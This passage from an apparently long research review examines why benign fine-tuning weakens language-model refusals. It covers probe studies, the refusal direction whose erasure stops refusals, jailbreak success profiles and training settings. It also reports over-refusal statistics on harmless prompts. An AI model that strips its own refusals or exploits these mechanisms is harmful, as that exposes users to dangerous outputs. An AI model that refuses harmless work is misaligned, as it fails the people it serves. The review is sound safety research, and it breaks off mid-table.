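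In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such refusals to the harmless parts of harmful requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains ordinary phrases about asking for help and making a video, and a model may learn to refuse those too. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. A model trained only on refusals refused all of these harmless versions. A model trained on both refusals and harmless data refused 71.4% of them, but only 45.4% after GPT-4o rewrote them to be much less like the original requests.

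Xue and colleagues then used the harmless versions as training data. They started from a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified so that it rarely refused, and trained it on the same refusals with different harmless examples.

| Harmless training examples | Refusals on Koala (ordinary requests) | Refusals on GSM8K (math) | ASR on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 5.0% | 0% | 85.7% |
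| About 22,000 from Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched to the refusals | 21.1% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

With the 248 matched examples, the model refused far fewer ordinary requests than with the much larger general set, but still four times as many as before. ASR was also slightly higher. Less similar harmless examples lowered ASR but raised refusals on Koala to between 55% and 60%.

SafeStyle matches the style of refusals to the harmless data, while Xue and colleagues do the reverse. Both methods make a style less useful for predicting whether to answer. In the simple model, if harmless requests in a style get answers and harmful ones get refusals, training doesn't make $w_s$ grow in either direction, so the model has to rely on whether the request is harmful. At least one developer now does something close to this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on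 both harmful and harmless tasks, in formats that include single requests, longer conversations and tool use.

Adding more refusal examples increases the risk that a model will refuse harmless prompts. With 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applied their recipe to newer models and found that they refused over 20% of prompts that only seem toxic. *DataRx* (2026) reports that mixing more safety data into GSM8K generally lowered the attack success rate but increased unnecessary refusals. With one safety dataset, adding more examples sometimes raised the attack success rate, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm.

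Matching the style of the training data can add to the problem of models refusing harmless questions. Eiras and colleagues' paraphrased examples typically led to more of these refusals than ordinary safety examples did, although fewer than the original Llama model gave. The wording of the refusals may matter too, since *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the stock refusal statement, as distinct from the reasons given for refusing, contributes significantly to unnecessary refusals.

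### Similar safety data before and during fine-tuning

Hsiung and colleagues found that models lost more of their safety when their original safety data resembled the later task, yet SafeStyle adds safety data that resembles the task. The order of training probably explains the difference. If the model is trained on refusals only before the task, nothing in the later data corrects it as it stops refusing. Including refusals in the later data means that every lost refusal produces an error, which training then reduces.

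A rough formula shows how similarity could have opposite effects. Let $r$ be the model's tendency to refuse a harmful request for a poem. During training on a mixture of refusals and harmless poems, it changes by about

$$\Delta r \approx \eta\left(k_{\text{safe}}\,e_{\text{safe}} - k_{\text{task}}\,e_{\text{task}}\right)$$

where $k_{\text{safe}}$ and $k_{\text{task}}$ are the request's similarity to the refused requests and to the harmless ones, and $e_{\text{safe}}$ and $e_{\text{task}}$ are the total errors the model still makes on each set. If the refusals all came earlier, the first term is missing, and similarity to the task only speeds up the loss. In a mixture, $e_{\text{safe}}$ grows as refusals weaken, until the two terms balance at

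$$e_{\text{safe}} = \frac{k_{\text{task}}}{k_{\text{safe}}}\,e_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose $k_{\text{task}}$ is 0.6. If the refusal examples are also about poems and $k_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, the error on refusals at the balance point is two thirds of the error on the task. If they are in another style and $k_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.3, it is twice the error on the task. Refusal examples that match the style of the task data therefore preserve refusals better in a mixture.

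The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Much of the gap that Hsiung and colleagues measured existed before the later training. They compared activations for whole examples, including the answers, whereas SafeStyle changes only the style of the requests. Two datasets could have similar request styles but different activations, or the reverse.

The closest experiment on timing is by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced refusals and rewritten harmful texts at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% was among the safest choices, both right after pretraining and after later fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems. An earlier start also meant more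 safety data in total, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. It also varied timing only within pretraining and did not test whether safety data that more closely resembled the math problems would change the results.

To test directly whether training order explains the conflict, one could write the same 50 refusals as poems and in plain style, then train on each version in separate runs, either just before fine-tuning on 10,000 poems or mixed in with them. If order is the explanation, the poem refusals should work better than the plain ones when mixed in, but no better, or worse, when they come first.

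## What changes inside the model: probes on 138 fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests more often may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. Its attack success rate (ASR) would be the same in either case, but the repair would differ. Developers would have to teach the distinction again if it is gone, but if it remains, they would only have to restore the step that turns it into a refusal.

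Cao and colleagues looked for the distinction inside 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They could still detect it at the end of the request in every version, including those that answered most harmful requests. In the versions with weakened refusals, the change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer began.

### Frozen probes at two positions

The eight models belong to the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each one with LoRA on five harmless datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds, which gave 120 versions. They made the other 18 by updating all the weights of two models on three of the datasets.

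A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. This one computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$ at one layer and one token. Cao and colleagues chose $w$ and $b$ so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low in the original chat model. They then froze the probe and applied it to the fine-tuned versions to test whether the information about harmfulness was still where the original model had it. A new probe for each version could have found that information even if fine-tuning had moved it.

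They read the activations at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, where the model has processed everything the user wrote. The second is the last of the fixed chat template tokens that follow the request and mark the start of the model's turn. At this token, which is a line break in Llama, the model computes the first token of its answer.

One of their measures is AUROC, or AUC, which is 1 when every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay near 1 while the two groups move much closer together. They therefore also measured the distance between the groups:

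$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $\mu$ is a group's average score, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. A retention of 1 means that the probe separates the groups as well as before. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the averages start 8 standard deviations apart. At a retention of 0.38, they would be about 3 standard deviations apart, but AUROC would fall only from almost exactly 1 to 0.98.

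### Intact at the request, weaker before the answer

At the last token of the request, AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. This held even for a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The activations had moved quite far in many versions, but this did not bring harmful and harmless requests closer together along the probe's direction.

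At the last token of the template, median retention was 0.38 in the versions whose ASR had risen by at least 10 points, and 0.87 in the others. The more ASR had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87). The representations of harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while those of harmless requests had stayed in place. In the versions with weakened refusals, the probe with its original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

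All fine-tuning on answers affects the token where answers begin, so some change at this position is expected. To see how much, Cao and colleagues froze another probe, which detects whether a request is long. Its separation also fell at the end of the template, but the difference between versions with and without weakened refusals was much smaller. The table gives median retention for this control and several other checks.

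| Check | End of request, refusals weakened | End of template, refusals weakened | End of template, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe for each version | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Harmful and harmless requests of equal length | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
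| Probe for length instead of harm | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

A new probe recovered some of the lost separation, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information and partly reduced it.

The drift also differed between requests to the same model. Positions are measured on a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1. At the end of the template, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned version answered had a median position of 0.39, while those it refused were at 0.62. At the end of the request itself, the answered ones were still at 0.95. The original model's scores hardly predicted which requests a fine-tuned version would answer (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance), so the answered requests were not mainly ones that had been borderline from the start.

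The drift began early in the runs that ended with weakened refusals. After 25 of the 200 training steps, their median retention was already 0.50, and ASR had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect this order if the drift weakens refusals, but the same changes in the weights could also cause both.

Retention is not comparable between models. Qwen3-32B versions with weakened refusals kept 0.57 to 0.76 of the separation, while some Gemma versions that mostly kept their refusals retained only 0.42 to 0.50. A company could use the probe to rank several fine-tuned versions of one model without generating any answers, but not to estimate the ASR of a model it hasn't tested.

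### What a probe shows

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three base models without safety training and obtained AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944. Probes on the chat models built from them scored only slightly higher, at 0.946 to 0.976. Most of the separation therefore seems to come from pretraining, and a model can have it without any tendency to refuse. The separation persists after fine-tuning, which rules out one explanation of lost refusals but doesn't show that much of the safety training has survived.

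The near-perfect scores also depend on which requests are used. Cao and colleagues took the harmful ones from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones mostly from Dolly, so a probe could partly be detecting the style of the source. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of about 0.84. When Cao and colleagues used requests from new sources, the original models' AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96, and it was 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful. Retention at the end of the request also fell to 0.84 in versions with weakened refusals, though the loss at the template's end was still much greater. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests therefore largely survives outside the original test set.

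Harmful fine-tuning has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues trained six chat models on 100 harmful examples each and then applied frozen probes, which still usually scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones. But with the original threshold, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 measurements, because the scores had shifted so far that the threshold no longer fell between the two groups.

### Instruction data and task data

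Cao and colleagues used two kinds of training data. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming) contain varied instructions. GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) each contain a single kind of task. The table gives the average ASR over the three LoRA runs for each model and dataset.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 47% | 45% | 39% | 0% | 1% |
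| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 26% | 28% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Ministral-8B | 24% | 66% | 50% | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1% | 23% | 38% | 9% | 28% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 17% | 19% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 19% | 15% | 19% | 2% | 1% |

The last model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In the other seven, Alpaca raised ASR by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. Among the task data, only the math problems did so, and only in OLMo-2-13B. Updating all the weights raised ASR more than LoRA did, to between 54% and 84% in Llama and between 41% and 71% in Qwen3-8B after training on instructions.

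Surface overlap would predict most of these results. The harmful test requests are instructions, many of which tell the model to write, explain or list something. They have the same form as Alpaca's requests and little in common with math word problems. Code-Alpaca also fits, because its requests cover different subjects but are still mostly commands to produce something.

However, Cao and colleagues did not measure overlap, and the datasets differ in other ways that could explain the result. Alpaca's answers are explanations and lists, as answers to harmful requests would be, whereas GSM8K's answers are calculations. Earlier work by He and colleagues showed that the form of the answers can weaken refusals even when the requests stay the same. Comparing whole datasets can't separate that effect from the effect of requests that resemble harmful ones.

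Differences between models are harder to explain by overlap. Code-Alpaca was the most damaging dataset for Ministral-8B but much less damaging than GSM8K for OLMo-2-13B. The datasets and test requests were the same for every model, so surface overlap alone can't explain why the order changed. Springer and colleagues found another exception in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose score on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after LoRA training on 100 GSM8K problems and to 2.68 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, neither dataset changed the score much. Chance also affects the results. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, the three seeds for one model and dataset differed by up to 26 points.

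The XSTest result weakly suggests that a request's grammatical form matters. Median retention at the template's end was 0.80 for these mostly short questions, compared with 0.38 for the main test requests. Harmful questions may have drifted less because the instruction data contained more commands. But XSTest's harmful requests are also unusually blunt, and its harmless ones have similar wording, so the difference may be unrelated to grammar.

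Individual requests could provide a better test. In one example, the request was for a list of tools for collecting email addresses. Training Llama on Alpaca moved the request's position at the end of the template from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered with a numbered list. A request about identity theft that did not ask for a list stayed near 1, and the model refused it. The list format seems to explain the difference, but the email request was also milder and started closer to the harmless side. Sorting all 288 harmful test requests by their overlap with the training data would show whether those with more overlap generally drift further. Cao and colleagues published the requests, scores and labels, so other researchers could do this without training any models.

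### The refusal direction

Earlier work explains why the end of the template is a sensible place to look. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, at one of the template tokens. The result is the refusal direction $r$. They could then erase this direction from any activation $h$:

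$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\,r$$

The new activation $h'$ has no component along $r$ and is otherwise unchanged. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect, this is causal evidence, which a probe can't provide.

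In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found another direction, for harmfulness itself, in the activations at the end of the request. Pushing activations along this direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing a model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful.

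Cao and colleagues measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along both directions in their fine-tuned models. In models with weakened refusals, this separation fell to a median of 0.43 of its original value along the refusal direction but stayed at 1.01 along the harmfulness direction. *DataShield* and an audio study by Roh and colleagues also suggest that models largely keep their ability to detect harm after benign fine-tuning.

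A single refusal direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and reports a distinct direction for each. It also reports that the directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the directions for other refusals, such as those given because a request is unclear. An average over all harmful requests could therefore hide larger losses for some kinds of harm. This might be relevant to Qi and colleagues' 2023 finding that refusals weakened most for subjects such as malware and fraud.

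### A damaged output pathway

Guo and colleagues also concluded that benign fine-tuning damages the step from detecting harm to refusing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals and then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples. To follow the answer as it formed, they used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers. This gives a score for every possible next token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. They then computed a margin between refusal and compliance:

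$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(x)_t$$

Here $z_\ell(x)_t$ is the score of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ for request $x$, and $R$ and $C$ are sets of tokens that typically begin refusals and compliant answers. Before fine-tuning, the margin became positive near the last layer, so refusal scored higher than compliance. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

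The researchers next copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, a technique called activation patching. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original margin. A large effect there is almost guaranteed, because the model's only remaining step is to turn those activations into token scores, so the result is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the last layer is mainly responsible for the change. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that later layers of the fine-tuned model pushed the answer back toward compliance.

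Guo and colleagues also found that refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000. In the model with 10,000 extra refusals, starting each answer with a refusal phrase cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%. They argue that the phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model's safety knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning.

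The phrase is weak evidence for this, because a similar opening worked almost as well on Qi and colleagues' base model, which had no safety training. The quick recovery is somewhat better evidence, but the LIMA model, which also started from a base model, learned to respond safely to most sensitive prompts from only 13 examples. Both results may therefore depend more on what a model learned in pretraining than on any remaining safety training.

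The two studies disagree about where the change occurs in the model. Guo and colleagues locate it in the last layers, particularly in the MLPs, which process each token separately. Refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in the last MLP, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. In Cao and colleagues' models, the versions with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

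Some of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. The logit lens can detect a change only once the activations resemble output tokens, which happens in the later layers, while a probe can detect it in any form. The training also differed, because Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs changed only the attention weights, which control how a model combines information from different tokens. Refusals still weakened in those runs, so the damage doesn't require changes to the weights in the last MLPs. Those MLPs could still be where the model turns altered input into a compliant answer.

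*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pruned weights from three chat models to reduce their ability to generate harmful answers, then fine-tuned them on Dolly. The pruned models' harmfulness scores were 88%, 59% and 32% lower than those of unpruned models with the same fine-tuning, with the smallest reduction in the largest model. Benign fine-tuning seems to release an ability that the model already has, and removing part of that ability makes its answers less harmful even if refusals weaken.

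### Curvature and the speed of the damage

Springer and colleagues' curvature argument is about how the weights change during training, while the probes measure what the activations contain. The two are compatible because the weights' path could bend toward the few directions that control refusals without disturbing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the activations.

The timing fits less well with their prediction that the loss of safe behavior grows at least with the fourth power of training time. In Cao and colleagues' runs with weakened refusals, the median rise in ASR doubled from 9 points after 25 steps to 18 after 50, then leveled off, reaching 22 after 200. The fourth-power law therefore doesn't describe most of the damage in these runs. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the early period it covers may have ended before step 25 and because ASR is not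 the quantity in the formula.

Springer and colleagues tested a related prediction by calculating how far the weight changes from training on seven datasets pointed in safety-sensitive directions. When they updated all the weights, this overlap score was higher for harmful data and bad advice than for dialogue summaries, random Alpaca examples and math problems. It did not clearly identify the 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples chosen by gradient similarity, although training on them raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

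### Are jailbreaks a different failure?

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) reported that successful jailbreaks resemble safe requests inside the model, which looks like the opposite of Cao and colleagues' result. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, they trained small models on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with the thing to perform it on, much as "design" can go with "a bicycle" or "a bomb". Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, and safety training taught the models to give an empty answer to unsafe ones.

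This training made a small change to the MLP weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs and moved their activations into a separate cluster. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models. To locate an input with activations $a$, they compared its distances from the average unsafe activation $\mu_U$ and the average safe one $\mu_S$:

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a - \mu_S \rVert$$

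A positive value means the input is closer to the safe cluster. In the small models, successful jailbreaks were much closer to it than ordinary unsafe inputs, and the change from safety training hardly affected these jailbreaks. When the researchers made that change larger than training had, one of the less robust models became harder to jailbreak.

This failure differs from the one after benign fine-tuning in at least one way. A disguise could hide a request's harm from the model, but a fine-tuned model receives the same plain sentence as before.

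The internal results may conflict less than they seem. Jain and colleagues averaged activations from the last input token into the answer, and for the jailbreaks they included only successful attacks. When a model is about to answer or has already started, its activations will probably resemble those for a safe request, whether or not it detected the harm earlier. Their measurement is therefore closer to Cao and colleagues' measurement at the end of the template, where activations for the harmful requests that models answered had also moved toward the harmless side. Jain and colleagues' main experiment did not separately measure activations at the end of the request, where the two failures might differ.

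A later paper, *HARC* (2026), reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the answer starts. Cao and colleagues note that other jailbreaks suppress only the refusal direction, as benign fine-tuning did in their models.

Writing a harmful request in a common style, such as a list, might make it look less harmful to the model, or it might only make the model more likely to answer. Researchers could tell these apart by giving a model the same request with and without the style and reading the activations at both positions. If the style lowers the score only at the end of the template, it weakens the refusal but leaves the harm as readable from the activations as before.

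## How much the data explain: 150 models trained alike

Models trained on the same data can fail to refuse different harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small chat models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Models built from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Models from separate runs on the same data differed noticeably, almost as much as models pretrained on different data. However, all 150 models received the same instructions and safety data. When the researchers replaced the safety data for a few of the base models, the prompts that succeeded changed more than they did with a new pretraining run.

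### A profile for each model

The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 different datasets. Chang and colleagues used three models with 1 billion parameters for each dataset, each with a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the texts. They trained all 75 base models on the same instruction and safety data from Tulu 3, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They did this twice for each base model, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 chat models.

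Each model then answered 3,212 harmful prompts, 20 times per prompt. Of these prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak. The other 1,212 came from HarmBench and combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of its answers that aren't refusals, and its profile is the list of these shares for all the prompts.

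With only 20 answers per prompt, chance affects every share. A model that answers a prompt half the time might do so 8 times in one set of 20 and 12 times in another, so even two identical models would not have perfectly correlated profiles. The researchers corrected for this noise with a standard formula:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the ordinary correlation between the profiles of models $a$ and $b$. The reliability $\rho$ of each profile measures how well the results from two halves of the model's answers agree, adjusted to the full 20 answers. For one typical pair of copies, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

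### Same data, different weaknesses

| What two models share, besides their later training data | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining dataset, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same for all 25 datasets. A new run lowered the correlation 5.4 times as much as a new dataset did, although Chang and colleagues had predicted that the dataset would matter at least as much as the run.

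A simple model turns these correlations into rough shares. Suppose that a chat model's vulnerability on prompt $x$ is the sum of four independent parts:

$$v(x) = c(x) + d(x) + u(x) + s(x)$$

The part $c$ is common to all the models, $d$ depends on the pretraining dataset, $u$ on the pretraining run, and $s$ on the order of the later training examples. If each part has the same variance in every model, the correlation between two models is the share of the variance that comes from the parts they share. The part common to all the models then accounts for 77.9% of the variance between prompts, the pretraining dataset for 3.2%, the pretraining run for 17.3%, and the order of later examples for 1.6%.

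The 3.2% is the share for pretraining data only. Every model had the same instructions and safety data, so any effect of those falls within the common part. That part also includes differences between the prompts themselves, since some jailbreaks work on almost any model. The experiment can't separate these influences.

Bigram overlap, which correlated with ASR inflation in OLMo models, depends only on the prompt and the training data. It would be the same for every run on the same data, so it can't explain why those runs fail on different prompts. Even a perfect measure of this kind could account for only about 81% of the variation in one of these models.

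Much of the agreement between runs arises because some templates are stronger than others and some requests get past a model more easily. Chang and colleagues estimated both effects on the HarmBench prompts and subtracted them. Copies of one run still correlated at 0.946, but separate runs on the same data correlated at only 0.421. Which template works with which request therefore seems to depend largely on the run.

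The differences between runs don't seem to depend on the particular seeds used. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the original seed and data order. The repeats still diverged because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences grew during training. Models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on that dataset.

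A jailbreak test on one model may be a poor predictor of results on another model with the same training data. The best of the 91 templates on one model was also the best in 67% of cases on a copy of the same run, but in only 27% on a separate run.

The judge doesn't explain the gap between copies and separate runs. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, and the gap in uncorrected correlation was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same answers. The prompts are deliberate jailbreaks, and the results may differ for ordinary wording. On plain harmful requests, separate runs agreed more closely, at 0.890, and copies agreed at 0.990.

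### How often a model fails

Two models can have the same attack success rate (ASR) while answering different harmful prompts. If one answers only prompts A and B out of four and the other answers only C and D, both have an ASR of 50%. The pretraining data could therefore affect the overall rate even if they hardly affect which prompts succeed.

Chang and colleagues estimated that the pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in average vulnerability between models, the run for 32% and the order of later examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, so the researchers don't claim that the dataset matters more than the run. The 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%, and with another judge the dataset accounted for only 23% and the run for 49%.

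Average vulnerability also differed fairly little between datasets, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A single model's vulnerability typically differed from its dataset's true average by about as much. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, the ranking contradicted the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. A study with one model per dataset could therefore easily conclude that a dataset is safer when its model only scored better by chance.

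### Replacing the safety data

To test whether their result depended on Tulu 3's safety data, Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples with the same number from five other public datasets. They matched the number of refusals of harmful requests and kept the other 755,338 instructions. The main test used three base models pretrained on one dataset, each trained on the later examples in two orders.

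The table compares these models with the ones trained on Tulu 3's safety data.

| Pretraining run | Safety data | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Both Tulu 3 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different | Both Tulu 3 | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same | Different | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different | Different | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

The researchers predicted that models from the same run would correlate above 0.811 even with different safety data. The actual correlation was 0.558, so changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts succeeded than changing the run did. They therefore limit their main conclusion to models with the same later training.

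Almost all of the extra disagreement was on the WildJailbreak prompts. On the HarmBench prompts, models from the same run with different safety data agreed slightly more than models from different runs with the same safety data. Tulu 3's safety data include 49,965 examples from WildJailbreak, and replacing the safety data removed them all. We would expect this pattern if the kinds of prompts in the safety data affect which similar prompts a model later refuses.

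Memorized prompts probably don't explain the result, because the researchers had already used a test based on eight-token sequences to remove test prompts that overlapped closely with the Tulu 3 training data. A low ASR that left little variation to compare doesn't explain it either, because the profiles of separate runs with the replacement data still correlated at 0.778 on the WildJailbreak prompts.

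Separate runs correlated at about 0.80 when they used the same safety data, averaged over the two sets, and at 0.47 when they used different safety data. By the same reasoning about shares, the difference suggests that roughly a third of the variation between prompts depended on the safety data, about twice as much as depended on the run. The same calculation gives a share of nearly half for WildJailbreak and about 9% for HarmBench.

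Removing the WildJailbreak examples lowered average vulnerability across all the prompts from 49% to 25%. Chang and colleagues had expected it to rise, as it should if those examples teach a model to refuse similar prompts. One possible reason is that over 40% of Tulu 3's safety examples are not refusals. WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests written like jailbreaks, and training on answers to them could teach a model to treat that style as a cue to answer, much as Xiao and colleagues proposed for lists and poems. Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

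The evidence for such a general claim is thin because it comes from one replacement dataset and mainly from three base models, all with 1 billion parameters. Six more base models, pretrained on mixtures that included the same dataset, gave similar correlations (0.553 and 0.578 for the two mixtures), but the replacement data were the same. The researchers also decided to split the results by prompt source only after seeing the overall figure.

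The two sets of safety data differed in other ways. Tulu 3's set included refusals of 10,087 harmless requests, and the replacement included none. A cleaner test would remove only the WildJailbreak examples from one model's training data and only the examples resembling the HarmBench jailbreaks from another's. If the resemblance matters, each model's profile should change mainly on the matching prompts.

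The experiment also left the ordinary instructions unchanged, so it supports a role for the safety data but doesn't test whether common instruction phrases weaken refusals.

### Which dataset features go with higher ASR

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues looked for features of fine-tuning data that predict ASR. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on six datasets and attacked each version with three automated methods. The table gives the average over the three attacks.

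| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 18.8% |
| Engineering questions | 1,131 | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Legal questions | 500 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 476 | 21.7% |
| LAT Harmful | 4,948 | 42.5% |
| CB Harmful | 4,994 | 61.7% |

The last two datasets pair harmful requests with compliant answers. The four ordinary datasets hardly differed in their effects. The rates are all multiples of 1.25 points, which implies about 80 test prompts. The largest increase after ordinary training, from 13.8% to 18.8% under one attack, was therefore only about four more successful prompts.

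The researchers then ranked the datasets by various features and compared each ranking with ASR.

| Feature of the fine-tuning data | Rank correlation with ASR |
|---|---|
| Length of answers | 0.714 |
| Toxicity of requests | 0.708 |
| Toxicity of answers | 0.701 |
| Variety of words in requests | 0.613 |
| Similarity of requests to their own answers | 0.038 |
| Positive sentiment of requests | −0.664 |
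| Variety of words in answers | −0.714 |

Pandey and colleagues compared each dataset's requests with its own answers, not with harmful requests or the original safety data. Their near-zero result for similarity therefore isn't evidence against the overlap explanation.

The strong correlations are also less informative than they look. Their p-values, such as 0.0009 for answer length, match a sample size of 18, so the analysis seems to treat six datasets under three attacks as 18 independent observations. With six observations, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none did. The correlation with toxicity may mainly reflect the difference between the two harmful datasets and the other four. The results for answer length and word variety could reflect the same pattern, because longer texts repeat more words.

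Pandey and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which splits a feature's estimated effect into an indirect part that works through an intermediate change and a direct part that doesn't. The intermediate change was how far the model's activations moved between points 50 training steps apart. For the toxicity of requests, the indirect effect was 0.82 and the direct effect 0.06, so 93% of the total seemed to work through this movement. For the toxicity of answers, only 10% did, but the estimated direct effect of 0.84 was not statistically significant (p = 0.588).

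This analysis can show cause and effect only if no other difference between the datasets affects both the activations and ASR. The six datasets differ in size, subject and harmfulness, so that assumption is hard to defend. Changing one feature of a single dataset and retraining the model, as Xiao and colleagues did with style, would give much stronger evidence.

### The same data with gentler training

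How a developer trains on the data can also affect whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and the batch size sets how many examples contribute to it. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poorly chosen settings cause much of the damage that other researchers attribute to benign data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and found settings that cut ASR from 15.96% to 4.62%, while the model's score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. With Alpaca, better settings cut ASR from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the instruction-following score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

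They repeated the Dolly experiment with two other models. Each cell gives the result with ordinary settings, then with the best settings they found.

| Model | ASR on plain harmful requests | ASR on WildJailbreak | Harmless jailbreak-style requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
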